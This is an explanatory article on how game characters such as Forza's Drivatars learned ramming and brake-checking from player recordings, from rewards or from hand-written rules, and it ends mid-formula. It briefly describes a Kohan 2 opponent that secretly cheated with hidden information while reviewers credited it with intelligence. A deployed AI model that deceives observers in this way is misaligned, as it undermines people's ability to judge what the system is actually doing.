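# Game agents that learned bad behavior from their players

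## How a game character can learn from its players

A game agent is a character that no person controls, such as a rival driver, an enemy soldier or a pet. Programmers usually write its behavior in advance, but in a small number of games, what people do while playing shapes how the agent behaves. The Forza racing series has Drivatars, computer-controlled drivers that in several of the games learned from recordings of real players. In Black & White, where the player is a god, a creature learns from the player's strokes and slaps. Agents like these have a reputation for picking up bad habits from people, such as ramming, cruelty or unsporting tactics. Some deserve it more than others, and it is easier to judge each case if you know how a habit could pass from a player to a character.

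### Why most characters follow hand-written rules

A hand-written character can be very simple. For *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025), Smid, van der Putten and Plaat built a simplified version of a Nintendo strategy game. Its ordinary enemy attacks whenever one of the player's units is within reach, and if several are, it chooses the one it can hurt most. These rules stay the same however often a player fights it. Bigger games need more structure. A finite state machine lists the conditions a character can be in (for a goalkeeper, "positioning" or "saving") and the events that switch it from one to another. A behavior tree arranges decisions as branches, which the game follows to reach an action. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts report in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that behavior trees are still among the most widely used techniques.

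The main reason game studios have made little use of machine learning is that designers want control over their characters. *What is Game AI?* (Dill, 2013) argues that a game character exists to give the player a particular experience, which designers describe in words like "fun" or "excitement", and nobody knows how to turn these into a quantity for a machine to maximize. A studio that relies on machine learning will therefore find it harder to get the character it wanted. Dill wrote that very few games had used machine learning for their core AI at that time. *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) reports interviews with seventeen people who make game agents, seven of whom stressed the designer's control. The participants from game studios mostly used state machines, behavior trees and similar tools, while those who used machine learning mostly worked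 in research laboratories. *Why Video Game AI does not Use Machine Learning* (2020), a post by a game AI programmer on the blog Probably Dance, adds that players must be able to understand the game they are playing.

Machine learning also takes time that studios do not have. When Sestini and colleagues trained a neural network to position the goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25, a training session at first took two to four days, for a game that can change daily during development. They cut this to about twelve hours. On a console, the network has 200 microseconds to process the situation and return a decision. Fixing an exploit, a tactic that wins by using a weakness in the game's rules or in an opponent's programming, took two to four hours of retraining, and each fix raised the risk that the network would lose something it had learned before. The team used the network only for positioning and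 left the rest of the goalkeeper to its hand-written rules. A character that uses machine learning may therefore still be mostly hand-written, which makes it harder to say where its bad habits came from.

### Copying recorded play

The most direct way for a game character to learn from players is imitation learning, in which the studio records people playing and trains an agent to act as they did. The recordings, called player data, may include steering, button presses, positions or typed text. Training uses these to produce a policy, the rule (often a neural network) by which the agent chooses an action in a given situation. The agent receives no reward for doing well and has only the demonstrations to learn from, as the survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) explains.

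Behavioral cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning: it predicts the recorded action from the situation. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) applied it to a well-known shooting game. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the settings θ of the network that satisfy

θ* = arg min Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

Here oᵢ is the i-th recorded situation, aᵢ is what the player did in it, π_θ is the policy, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the policy's prediction gets further from the recorded action. The sum runs over the whole recording and has no term for winning or good behavior. If players rammed, a policy that does not ram in the same situations incurs a penalty.

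Suppose a studio has recorded 1,000 corner entries in a racing game, and 60 of them (6%) end in deliberate ramming. In 75 of the entries, the driver is close behind another car and on the inside, and 45 of the 60 rams happen there. Drivers therefore ram 60% of the time in that position and about 1.6% of the time (15 of 925) in any other.

A policy that has learned these frequencies exactly can either choose its actions at random in the recorded proportions, which is called sampling, or always pick the most common action for the situation.

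| Situation | Entries | Rams in the recordings | Sampling policy (on average) | Commonest-action policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind, on the inside | 75 | 45 | 45 | 75 |
| Any other position | 925 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| All entries | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) | 75 (7.5%) |

The sampling policy rams about as often as people did, and in the same places. The policy that always picks the most common action rams every time it is close behind on the inside, and nowhere else. Its overall rate is only a little above the human one, but it must seem hostile to the driver in front. If drivers had rammed in 35 of those 75 entries instead of 45, ramming would no longer be the most common action, and the same policy would never ram.

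The Counter-Strike agent produces a probability for each possible action, and a game can sample from these probabilities. Maia, a family of chess programs described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), instead plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make. Always taking the likeliest action has a known drawback besides exaggeration. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) points out that an agent may go back and forth between two situations, choosing left, then right, then left again.

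The policy's behavior also depends on what the recording contains. If it includes the car's speed and position on the track but not the other cars, the policy cannot distinguish the 75 dangerous entries from the rest. A policy that samples its actions would then make the ramming swerve at random in about 6% of corners, sometimes with no car there to hit. A policy that always picks the most common action would never make it. The recording also leaves out the players' intentions. Somebody counted 60 rams as deliberate, but the recording shows the network only the steering and braking.

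The example makes cloning look better than it is, because it assumes that the agent meets the same mix of situations as the players did. Small errors take an agent into situations that are missing from the data, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that also covers robots, warns that closely matching the recorded actions does not guarantee success in use. A cloned driver that brakes slightly late may get closer to the car in front than any human player did, and hit it. The other driver will see this as aggression, though the agent did not copy it from anyone. Such clumsiness is common. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto and Pussinen, 2020) reports that agents cloned from human play in twelve games learned the basic rules but could not match people's scores. It also notes that, because people take time to react, recordings pair an action with a slightly later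 situation than the one that prompted it.

### Learning from reward and from watching

An agent can also learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. It adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number or other signal of how well it did, and the studio usually defines it. Sestini and colleagues, who also trained soldiers to navigate in the shooter Battlefield 6, rewarded them for getting closer to a target point and penalized them for bumping into obstacles.

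The player can supply the reward instead. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which a person watches the agent and signals from moment to moment how good or bad its behavior seems. The agent learns to predict these signals and does whatever it predicts the person will like best. Fifteen minutes of this feedback produced an agent that beat human players at the Atari game Bowling. A character taught this way can learn bad behavior that its player never showed, because the player only has to approve of it, perhaps because cruelty in a cartoon animal is funny.

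Approval and punishment always come late, however, because a person needs time to judge what happened and respond. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, this leaves the agent unsure which moment the signal refers to, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Warnell and colleagues assumed that a signal applies only to behavior between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If a virtual pet tramples a flower bed, sits down, and gets a slap, all within three seconds, this rule splits the blame between the trampling and the sitting in proportion to how long each lasted. The pet needs further slaps on other occasions to learn which of the two was being punished. A pet may therefore behave badly even though its player punished it, because the punishment came too late.

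The remaining way for a character to learn is to watch the player during the game and copy them. According to Wexler's *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (2002), the creature in Black & White may imitate what it sees the player doing. This is hard for a robot, which sees the results of an action but has no record of the action itself. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) addresses this by having the agent first act on its own to learn what its actions do, then use that knowledge to interpret what it watches. Games mostly avoid the problem because the program that runs the character also processes the player's commands. The designer must still decide which of the player's acts the character should copy, because a character that copies all of them will also copy vandalism.

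### When the learning happens, and whose play it uses

All of these methods can run before the game is released or while people are playing it. If training finishes before release, every buyer gets the same policy, and the studio's testers have a chance to find bad behavior first. Learning during play is surely harder to test, because testers cannot try out everything that players will go on to teach. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) lists testers' need for characters that behave predictably across many scenarios among the obstacles to machine learning in games. If a player complains about a character that stopped learning before release, the character cannot have learned the behavior from that player, though it may have learned it from others. As a middle course, the studio can collect play data after release, retrain the agent on its own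 servers and send out the result as an update.

An agent may copy one player or a group. Maia copies groups, with a separate model trained on the games of many people in each band of playing strength. A ghost is a computer-controlled opponent that copies one player's style. *Matilda* (2026), a work on imitating chess players, reports that adapting Maia to an individual took at least 5,000 of that person's games, and that with about 1,000 the unadapted program often predicted the person's moves better. A later method starts from a set of typical players and needs only about 20 games. *UBCL* (2025) describes an approach between copying a group and copying one player, in which a single network receives the player's identity as one of its inputs and reproduces that person's way of aiming or moving.

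A game character that copies one player can be recognizable even if it copies only part of how that person plays. Smid and colleagues trained enemies on the recorded moves of the participants in their study, who then played against them. The enemies imitated defense well but not attack, and the participants recognized their own retreating tactics.

How a bad habit shows up depends on whose play the agent learned from. Suppose the 1,000 corner entries came from 20 drivers, 50 entries each, and three drivers did all the ramming. A sampling agent built from everyone's data would ram in 6% of corners. If each driver had a separate ghost, seventeen ghosts would never ram and three would ram in 40% of their corners.

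### Three questions for every case

To say that an agent learned its bad behavior from players is to make a causal claim, and it needs an answer to each of these:

1. Did players behave this way?
2. Could the learning method carry the behavior over to the agent?
3. Can one rule out other causes, namely the reward, hand-written rules, difficulty settings and viewers' expectations?

Evidence that some players behave a certain way is often the easiest to find, but it is the weakest evidence that an agent learned the behavior from them. Ramming is common in online racing, for example. To have taught an agent to ram, the people whose play it learned from must have done it often enough to influence the agent. If the agent learned from rewards given by players, they must have encouraged the behavior, but they need not have done it themselves.

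The learning method limits which behavior an agent can pick up from players. An agent that learned only from steering and braking cannot have learned insults. A policy that always picks the most common action will not reproduce a trick that a few players used occasionally, but one that samples its actions will reproduce it about as rarely as they did.

Most of the difficulty lies in other causes. An agent that is rewarded for finishing first and not penalized for contact may learn to ram other cars without ever seeing a human drive. Hand-written rules can also change the actions of a learned policy. When the network behind the Mirror Mode enemy chooses an attack that is out of range, a script may substitute a random tile that is in range, so some of the enemy's moves come from neither the player nor the network. Difficulty settings also affect an agent's behavior. Jacob and colleagues mention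 the practice of adding noise to a computer opponent's aim to give weaker players a chance, and noise in the steering of a racing game could plausibly cause collisions.

Viewers' expectations are harder to measure. Dill observes that players often explain a character's behavior in ways far more complex than the program behind it. He worked on the strategy game Kohan 2, in which the computer opponent cheated by using information it had not earned. No reviewer noticed, and many of the intelligent behaviors that reviewers credited to it were side effects of the cheating. Players presumably read too much into bad behavior as well. A player who has heard that the opponents learn from real people will tend to see a real person's spite in what may be a bug.

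Training logs would help show whether an agent learned a bad behavior from its players, and so would training the same agent twice, with and without the suspect recordings. Studios rarely publish either, so most of the evidence is what developers have said and what players have reported. Developers know which method the game uses but may prefer a more entertaining story, and players can describe the behavior but can't see its cause. The most useful accounts describe a specific change, such as removing certain recordings, after which the behavior stopped, because that is the closest available evidence to a comparison of the two trained agents.

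## Forza Motorsport: drivers trained on millions of players

Forza Motorsport is a series of racing games that Turn 10 Studios develops for Microsoft's Xbox consoles. Its computer-controlled opponents are called Drivatars, a blend of "driver" and "avatar", and they also appear in Forza Horizon, a sister series set in open country. For most of the series' history, Turn 10 intended each Drivatar to drive like a particular person, and in the later games the car carries that person's name. Forza is the strongest candidate for a game whose opponents learned to ram from its players, because the studio has said this happened. In July 2023 its creative director, Chris Esaki, blamed reckless players for unsafe opponents and announced that the next game would no longer copy anyone's driving. The Drivatar technology had changed a great deal by then, and his explanation fits some versions better than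 others.

### The first Drivatar: one player on one console

Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, developed the original system for the first Forza Motorsport, released in 2005. *Personalized behavior of computer controlled avatars in a virtual reality environment* (Herbrich, Tipping and Hatton, 2006), a patent Microsoft applied for in 2003, describes the method step by step, though the released game may have differed.

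The inventors thought computer drivers were too good to be convincing. These drivers followed a designer's ideal path, the racing line, and corrected themselves 50 or 60 times a second, which no person can do. Human drivers turn in too early, brake too hard and vary from lap to lap, and the inventors wanted to capture these faults. In their main example, the player hits the wall on one lap, and the recording keeps the collision as part of that person's style.

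The method has four steps:

1. Designers cut the track into segments, such as a straight or a sharp bend, and describe each one by its shape and, if they wish, by its surface and the time of day.
2. The player drives several laps. For each segment the game stores the car's path on every lap as a series of steering angles at fixed points. It can also store a mirror image, so that one right-hand bend yields a left-hand bend too.
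3. Before a race, the program compares each segment of the coming track with every segment in the player's recordings. It picks one of the player's laps at random for each recorded segment and blends the chosen paths, giving more weight to segments that resemble the new one.
4. During the race, a separate control program keeps steering the car back toward the blended path.

The third step lets a Drivatar drive a track that its owner has never seen. In simplified notation, the path for segment i of the new track is

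Lᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ

Here Sⱼ is the player's chosen path through recorded segment j, and the weight wᵢⱼ is larger the more segment j resembles segment i. Suppose the weights for a new corner are 0.7 for a hairpin the player has driven and 0.3 for a gentler bend. If the player steered at 40 degrees at the midpoint of the hairpin and 20 degrees at the midpoint of the bend, the Drivatar will steer at 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34 degrees at the midpoint of the new corner. If the player turns in late everywhere, the Drivatar will too. Designers can adjust how fast the weight falls as segments become less alike, which determines whether a few close matches or much of the recording shapes the result.

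This method is much less suited to learning how to ram, because the features the inventors use to describe a segment do not include other cars. The Drivatar of a player who rams may therefore swerve on an empty road, like any agent whose recordings omit the other cars. The inventors mention a version that would account for events during the race, but they do not develop it. In a companion patent, *Mixture model for motion lines in a virtual reality environment* (Herbrich, Hatton and Tipping, 2008), the designers draw a second line beside the ideal one, and the control program moves the car onto it when another car is in the way. If the released game worked like this, a Drivatar's behavior around other cars came mostly from the game's designers.

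AI and Games' *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021), an article from a video series on game technology, describes the released system as a Bayesian neural network. Unlike an ordinary network, which has one set of internal numbers and gives one answer to each situation, a Bayesian network has many sets, each with a probability. The program can therefore run it several times to get several suggestions for steering and acceleration, each with a level of confidence. According to the article, the Drivatar took the suggestion with the highest confidence. Herbrich and colleagues instead chose among the player's laps at random, which would have kept a player's occasional collision with the wall. The highest-confidence rule would probably have dropped it.

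In either version, only the owner could teach the Drivatar. According to AI and Games, the Drivatar in the first four games was a small file on the console's hard disk, which the owner could carry to another console on a memory card. The other opponents came from data Turn 10 had prepared and put on the game disc. In Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* (2013), Dan Greenawalt, the studio's creative director, compared the original Drivatar to a Tamagotchi, a virtual pet, because only the player could affect it. A Drivatar that drove badly had therefore either learned this from its owner or met something missing from the recordings. AI and Games notes that it had difficulty with new tracks and knew only the cars its owner had driven.

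### Forza Motorsport 5 and the move to Microsoft's servers

Turn 10 could observe its players on a large scale before it used them to train opponents. In *Off With Their Assists*, Debeauvais, Zimmermann and colleagues (2014) analyzed 24 million races by more than 200,000 players of Forza Motorsport 4. They studied driving assists, which brake or change gear for the player, and found that sizeable groups of players never switch some of them off. This makes it harder to copy people's driving, because a recording of a player who uses braking assists includes braking done by the game.

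Forza Motorsport 5 came out in November 2013 with the new Xbox One console, and its Drivatars learned from every player who connected to the internet. Microsoft advertised the change heavily. In June 2013 Turn 10 promised "the end of AI" in its series, as Kotaku's *Forza 5‘s ‘Driveatar’ Will Mimic Your Style for Others to Race Against* reported, and said a player's profile would include acceleration, aggression, behavior in traffic and how the player takes corners. Siliconera's *Forza Motorsport 5 Learns From You To Create More Human-Like AI* added "dirty tricks" to the list.

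The game recorded how the player drove, including how they took turns and used the brake (Helgeson 2013, *Turn 10 Talks Drivatars, Cars, And Cloud Power In Forza 5*). The console sent the data to Microsoft's servers, which turned it into an artificial driver called a Drivatar, and other people's consoles downloaded it as an opponent. The game had to connect to the internet at least once. According to Siliconera, it came with Drivatars trained by Turn 10's staff and some members of the community, and it then asked players to download a fresh set. If somebody played offline for weeks, the console kept recording and sent the data at the next connection. A journalist from Engadget needed almost an hour of racing to establish a profile. When a Drivatar raced in other people's games, it earned credits that its owner could spend on cars.

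One person's recordings cover few situations, a weakness of the original system that learning from everyone helped with. *Forza Horizon 2*, an article on Microsoft's official news site Xbox Wire, explains that opponents in the new version learned from their own players and that the system also studied the whole player population. Turn 10 never fully published the method, but according to NeoGAF user cormack12's summary of the video version of the AI and Games article, the system sorted the track into twelve kinds of segment. It could then presumably apply what it had learned about a player's driving in one tight left-hander to others of the same kind.

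A Drivatar could more easily handle cars its player had never driven because it did not have to control them unaided. AI and Games describes a hand-built layer, the AI controller, which works out the steering and speed a given car needs to follow the racing line. The Drivatar adjusts this layer so that the car drives in a particular person's manner. When Turn 10 changed the physics for Forza Motorsport 6, it put the old Drivatars into the new game, and they could drive its cars the same day, Greenawalt told Gamereactor in *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*. For Forza Horizon 2, where drivers may leave the road, Xbox Wire reported that the system gave more weight to aggression and willingness to take shortcuts, and that the Drivatars began to find cross-country shortcuts of their own. It is unclear whether any player had taken these shortcuts before.

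Microsoft meant Drivatars to copy players' aggression. In Xbox Wire's *How “Forza Motorsport 5” is Defining New Generation Racing* (2013), the company promised that an aggressive expert's Drivatar would race exactly the same way in other people's games. Kotaku questioned how such opponents would improve on the typical online racer, who never brakes and crashes through traffic.

### The brake-checking example

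In a 2013 interview with the site Xbox360Achievements, quoted by Operation Sports, Greenawalt also explained how the system would learn a trick in which a driver brakes suddenly while another car is following closely. Racing drivers usually call this brake-checking, and it forces the driver behind to brake hard or crash. Greenawalt said the system doesn't need the concept. If, say, 300,000 out of a million people do it, the system learns that people do it, on which tracks and in which cars they do it, where the other cars are at the time, and whether the victim is a friend.

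The 300,000 are hypothetical, and Greenawalt was speaking before the game came out, so the example shows what Turn 10 intended, not what the Drivatars later did. It does show that the method could in principle pass a dirty trick from players to opponents. The features listed for the 2003 design left out other cars. Here the system learns partly from their positions, so it can learn a maneuver that only makes sense with a car behind.

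His figure counts people, but a policy depends on how often they do something. Suppose each of the 300,000 brake-checks on one in every hundred occasions when a car is close behind, and the other 700,000 never do. Brake-checking then happens on 0.3% of these occasions overall. A policy that always picks the most common action would never brake-check, and one that samples actions in proportion to their frequency would do so 0.3% of the time. To produce a habit that players would notice, the system must find circumstances in which brake-checking is much more common, or copy individual players.

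Greenawalt said the system would learn from the player population where and against whom people brake-check, but that not every Drivatar would be able to do it, because each player had to train their own Drivatar to brake-check. If the system worked as he described, a Drivatar that brake-checked had an owner who did so too.

The same process was also supposed to pass on good driving. At the studio, Greenawalt had seen three cars go cleanly side by side through a corner, which he said computer drivers hardly ever do. But the system could learn brake-checking without understanding what it was, so it couldn't tell that other players would hate it, and Turn 10 had to supply that knowledge.

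### Filters, bans and the aggression setting

The studio left certain driving out of the data and also blocked the Drivatar from doing certain things on the track, even if it had learned them.

In 2013, Siliconera asked Brian Ekberg, the game's community manager, about players who might deliberately train "Griefatars" (griefing means spoiling other people's game for fun). He said the game would stop recording if a player turned around and drove against the traffic. He was less worried about players who were merely bad at driving, since an occasional poor race would not ruin a Drivatar and it would improve along with its owner. According to cormack12, the system also ignored rewinds, which let a player undo a mistake and take the corner again. Otherwise, a player could have produced a flawless Drivatar by repeating every corner until it went well.

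Driving the wrong way is easy to filter because a program can detect it from the car's direction alone. Ramming is much harder because the recording does not show whether the player meant to hit the other car, and discarding every collision would lose Turn 10 much of what people do in a crowded first corner. Ekberg did not mention a filter for ramming.

After the move to the servers, the opponents began to show "weird inaccuracies" as large amounts of new data arrived, and the developers had to find ways to classify and refine it, according to Dexerto's report on a 2020 interview that Greenawalt gave to Ars Technica. Dexerto gives no example of an inaccuracy, so this is evidence that unsorted player data made the opponents worse, but not that it made them ram. The Forza forum thread *Drivatar tech and behavior* lists the chapters of the Ars Technica video. One chapter covers brake-checking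 along with the classification of lines around the track, so the trick from 2013 was still a topic seven years later.

According to cormack12's summary, some of Turn 10's bans prohibited Drivatars from spinning in circles, driving backwards and running into another car in a corner to slow down. Microsoft had earlier presented the last of these as part of the system's appeal, writing on Xbox Wire in 2014 that some opponents "may even use your car to bounce off of in tight turns". Presumably, Turn 10 either added that ban later or already had one that missed some cases.

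Greenawalt's system combined the learned part with ordinary "if this happens, do that" programming. According to Dexerto, a broader rule stopped the Drivatar of anyone outside the player's circle of Xbox friends from deliberately hitting the player's car. This applied even if the person behind the Drivatar drove with a lot of contact, because the Drivatar might meet players who hated that kind of racing. The rule is good indirect evidence that Drivatars inherited rough driving, since Turn 10 would otherwise have had little reason to suppress it. It also makes any single Drivatar's behavior harder to interpret, because a stranger who rammed constantly would have a gentle Drivatar, while a friend who rammed only occasionally could have one that still rammed.

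Forza Motorsport 6 (2015) gave players their own control over Drivatar behavior, a setting called "Limit Aggression". Greenawalt told Gamereactor that the studio had added it at fans' request, to stop Drivatars driving "like jerks" while keeping their humanity. According to Forza Support's *Difficulty Assists and Drivatars*, the setting prevents Drivatars from blocking or sideswiping, and they behave as they have learned to when it is off.

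Players disagreed about whether the limit on Drivatar aggression helped. In the forum thread *Limit aggression*, one noticed no difference and another found the Drivatars somewhat calmer, though they still brake-checked in corners and rear-ended the player's car. This may be because the setting is officially described as stopping blocking and sideswiping, with no mention of brake-checking or rear-ending. A player in another thread, *Is there any word on the Drivatar aggression setting?*, thought the setting made matters worse. This player wrote that with the limit on, each car kept to a single line and reacted too late to anything in its way, so the whole field piled up behind you if you parked across a hairpin. With it off, the player wrote, most Drivatars tried to avoid collisions. Another player in the thread had always kept the limit on and had no complaints.

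If that player was right, some of the collisions happened because cars failed to react to others, a fault they could have had without learning it from players. Difficulty settings could also have had an effect, since Engadget reported that opponents became more aggressive on the harder presets. Those presets may have selected Drivatars of faster and more ruthless people, or the designers may have programmed the added aggression.

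### How one rammer in twenty spoils many races

It does not take many bad drivers to give a system like this a bad name. Suppose that one driver in twenty rams, that each Drivatar copies its owner faithfully, and that a race draws eleven opponents at random. The chance that all eleven are clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself eleven times, so the chance of at least one rammer is

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

43% of races contain a rammer, even though 95% of drivers never ram anyone. A player has a 94% chance of meeting at least one rammer over five such races. The table gives the share of races with a rammer under other assumptions.

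| Share of drivers who ram | 11 opponents | 23 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 21% |
| 1 in 20 | 43% | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 91% |

The more opponents a race has, the more likely it is that at least one of them rams other cars. For a studio to have rammers in no more than a tenth of its races with 23 opponents, fewer than one driver in 200 could be a rammer, which seems unrealistic to expect of people playing a game.

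If three of the eleven opponents are friends, the rule that only friends' Drivatars may hit the player cuts the share of races with a rammer from 43% to 14%. But a Drivatar appears much more often in the races of its owner's friends than in those of strangers, according to Ctrl.blog's *Forza's social interactions with your friends' clones are a bit creepy*. A player with one reckless friend may therefore meet the same rammer repeatedly, and most other players will never meet him.

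### Did Drivatars resemble their owners?

The calculation assumes that Drivatars copy their players faithfully, but players disagreed about how accurate the copies were. The Ctrl.blog writer complained to a friend that the friend's Drivatar had rammed him and ruined many of his turns, and he removed the friend from his list for a while. The friend had no idea what he meant. In the thread about the aggression setting, a player reported that the few of his friends who dive into corners and try to speed past on the inside had Drivatars that did the same.

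Other players saw no resemblance. In *Drivatar tech and behavior*, one player said he never felt he was racing his friends. Another knew from experience that his nephew would ram him at the first opportunity, but the nephew's Drivatar had "all the sharp edges of the character sanded off". His account is more useful than a general complaint because he knew how his nephew drove and could tell how the Drivatar differed. The rule about strangers would not explain the difference if the two were friends on Xbox. The aggression limit might, or a filter that had discarded the nephew's worst moments. The network may also have settled on his most common actions and dropped the occasional ram.

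Turn 10's design of the later games may explain why so many Drivatars seemed alike. Forza Motorsport 7 (2017) had only three driving lines, which the developers had added by hand, as Wccftech (2023) reported from a Turn 10 broadcast. In the 2003 patent, the path around the track came from the player. If every Drivatar in the 2017 game followed one of three hand-made lines, a friend's style could only show in smaller matters, such as braking points or the willingness to force a way past. A player in the *Limit aggression* thread had already complained that the Drivatars in the previous game mostly acted the same, stuck to the braking line and attempted suicidal passes.

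Neither group of players could test its impression, because everyone could see the name above each car. A better test would hide the names and ask players to match each Drivatar to a friend. Turn 10 also had the data to compare how often each person hit other cars with how often that person's Drivatar did, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

The Drivatars could also have learned to drive more roughly than their players do against other people. Forza Motorsport 5 recorded people while they played offline, when all their opponents were Drivatars, and many players are surely rougher with a computer-controlled car than with a person who can complain. The system would then have learned how people treat Drivatars and driven that way against people. A player whom a Drivatar had just pushed off the track might push back, and the console would record this too. The filter Ekberg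 described would not have stopped this cycle, because everyone in it was driving in the right direction. How much the cycle contributed to the Drivatars' behavior is unknown.

### Why Turn 10 stopped copying players

Esaki announced the change on 17 July 2023, in a broadcast about the next game, *Forza Motorsport*. He said that if you drove "like a little hooligan" or crashed into other cars, this carried over into the game and other people ended up racing against unsafe drivers. Turn 10 had therefore "ripped it all out", according to Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive* (2023). The article adds that the old system worked well only if most players drove cleanly, and that the earlier games hardly punished players for cutting corners or knocking others off the track. If the calculation above is roughly right, even a large majority of clean drivers would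 not have been enough.

In *AI opponents in Forza Motorsport*, a post on the Forza forum, Esaki (2023) gives two reasons for the new system. Turn 10 wanted opponents as fast as the fastest human drivers without cheats or "rubber banding", and it needed to reduce aggressive driving. Rubber banding means that the game secretly changes the performance of cars to keep a race close. According to Dexerto, when opponents in the older games got too far ahead, the game made their cars heavier and altered their aerodynamics until the player caught up. Esaki writes that such methods often cause "racing incidents". A car that suddenly slows down in front of the player is a hazard, and the player may well take it for a brake-check.

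The studio attributed bad behavior on the track to both the players' driving and its own programming, and it removed both causes at once. It also replaced the three hand-made lines with nineteen for each combination of track, car and weather, and rebuilt the controller that steers the cars. A Drivatar still has a friend's car, driver's suit and paintwork, but its driving now comes from machine learning in which the computer laps each track 26,000 times. Because all of this changed together, even a cleaner game would not have shown how much of the old ramming came from players.

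Esaki's account still carries weight because he worked for the studio that had the data, and he was admitting a flaw in a feature that Microsoft had advertised for years. But he also had a new system to promote, and a story about hooligans among the players is more entertaining than one about rubber banding and hand-made lines. It's reasonable to conclude that some of the ramming in the games from 2013 onward came from players. Players certainly rammed, the recorded data included aggression and behavior in traffic, and Turn 10 forbade strangers' Drivatars to hit people deliberately. It's unclear how much of the ramming came from players, and for the games before 2013 there is little reason to blame anyone but the Drivatar's owner and the designers.

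Turn 10 still learned from its players' collisions. Members of the team explain in *In the Garage* that the new game's automatic referee, which decides who is to blame for a crash, uses machine learning trained mostly on collisions between players. Recordings that had taught opponents to drive badly could serve as examples of fouls. Collisions continued after Turn 10 stopped training opponents on players' driving, as its *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* acknowledged, and Game Industry Library mentions a notoriously aggressive Drivatar from after the change, Bowie Knife99.

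## Forza after 2023: aggressive drivers that were not copies of players

Turn 10 said it stopped copying players because reckless people had produced reckless opponents. Its next game, *Forza Motorsport* (October 2023), is a rough test of that explanation, because its opponents no longer imitated anyone. Players still complained about ramming so often that within three months Turn 10 had made fixing aggressive opponents a top priority, which suggests that players had not been the only source of the problem. In 2026 an even more notorious Drivatar appeared in a sister game, and much of the press blamed the unknown person whose name was on the car.

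### A trained controller and 26,000 laps

As in the earlier games, an AI controller steers each car along a driving line, but Turn 10 changed how it produced both. In GamesRadar+'s *Forza Motorsport revolutionizes its use of machine learning* (2023), Greenawalt said the studio had stopped using machine learning to make a Drivatar's moment-to-moment decisions while the game was running. Instead, it used machine learning before launch to train the controller to handle every car, with every upgrade, in the wet and in the dry. A separate optimizer, a program that searches for the best solution to a problem, made the driving lines.

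The 26,000 simulated laps of each track were used to search for fast lines. TechRadar's *This AI improvement changes everything in Forza Motorsport* put this at about a month of nonstop driving, which works out to roughly 100 seconds a lap. According to Esaki, each line sets the car's path through a corner, its braking point, and its target entry and exit speeds. During a race, the Drivatar picks a line to suit the car and the conditions. Turn 10 does not seem to have published the reward or the details of the search, but everything Esaki listed is about driving fast, and none of it refers to other cars.

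The controller also became more precise. According to TechRadar, opponents in Forza Motorsport 7 and Forza Horizon 5 could only brake fully or not at all, and they imitated gentle braking by tapping the pedal, which made their brake lights flash. Anyone following such a car would have seen it brake hard for no obvious reason. This may explain some of the brake-checking that players of the older games reported, even if no player had taught the cars to do it.

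People still influenced the new opponents, but through feedback rather than recordings of their driving. Turn 10 wrote in 2025 that it had consulted players, professional racing drivers and those of its designers who race in their free time to get the opponents' pace and skill right. Such feedback seems unlikely to have passed on a stranger's habit of ramming. But the cars still carried players' names and paintwork, so someone shoved off the track by a car with a friend's name on it could easily conclude that the friend drove like that, even though the cars no longer copied players' driving.

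### First-corner pile-ups

Before the release, some players noticed that Turn 10 had mostly shown how fast the new opponents could lap. Under Esaki's post, one asked to see the first corner at the Nürburgring, Monza and Spa "with other cars on the track". Another asked whether the cars could race side by side without ramming. Esaki had promised that the opponents would make unscripted human mistakes, such as braking too late and running wide. These mistakes are harmless on an empty track but can cause a collision when another car is in the way.

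In the official forum's thread *AI is too aggressing during race and rams players*, players described opponents that turned into them while being overtaken, braked suddenly on straights, or slowed to about 40 km/h at the entrance to a fast corner. One wrote that the opponents kept pushing until the player's car spun or left the track. Players disagreed about the cause. One could not tell whether the opponents were too aggressive or "simply don't react as if you are there", while another thought all 23 opponents were addicted to the same driving line.

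Several players compared the opponents to bad human drivers. One felt surrounded by five-year-olds playing online, and another was reminded of a multiplayer race full of beginners. The new Drivatars no longer imitated players, so the resemblance must have had another cause, although in one of the older games it would have looked like good evidence that they had learned from beginners. Clumsy drivers arrive at corners too fast and fail to allow for the cars beside them, and a program can have both faults without being trained on beginners' driving.

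In January 2024, Top Gear's *Forza Motorsport developer promises to improve the AI, car progression and penalties* (2024) quoted Turn 10's list of player complaints: abrupt braking, slow exits from corners, too much braking in gentle bends, and cars that followed their lines too strictly. The studio said its priorities were "overly aggressive AI" and a cleaner run into the first corner, where many of these faults were worst. It closed the forum thread as fixed with an August 2024 update, after 60 players had voted for the complaint.

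In April 2025, Turn 10 published an explanation of why collisions still happened. In traffic, Drivatars often leave the ideal line that the simulation has calculated for them and improvise a "dynamic" one. They drive less well on this line, and may hit other cars, go off the track or make what the studio called "awkward mergers" as they try to return to the ideal line.

Some invented numbers show how a car could ram its neighbor in this way. A car's top speed through a corner is

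v = √(a × r)

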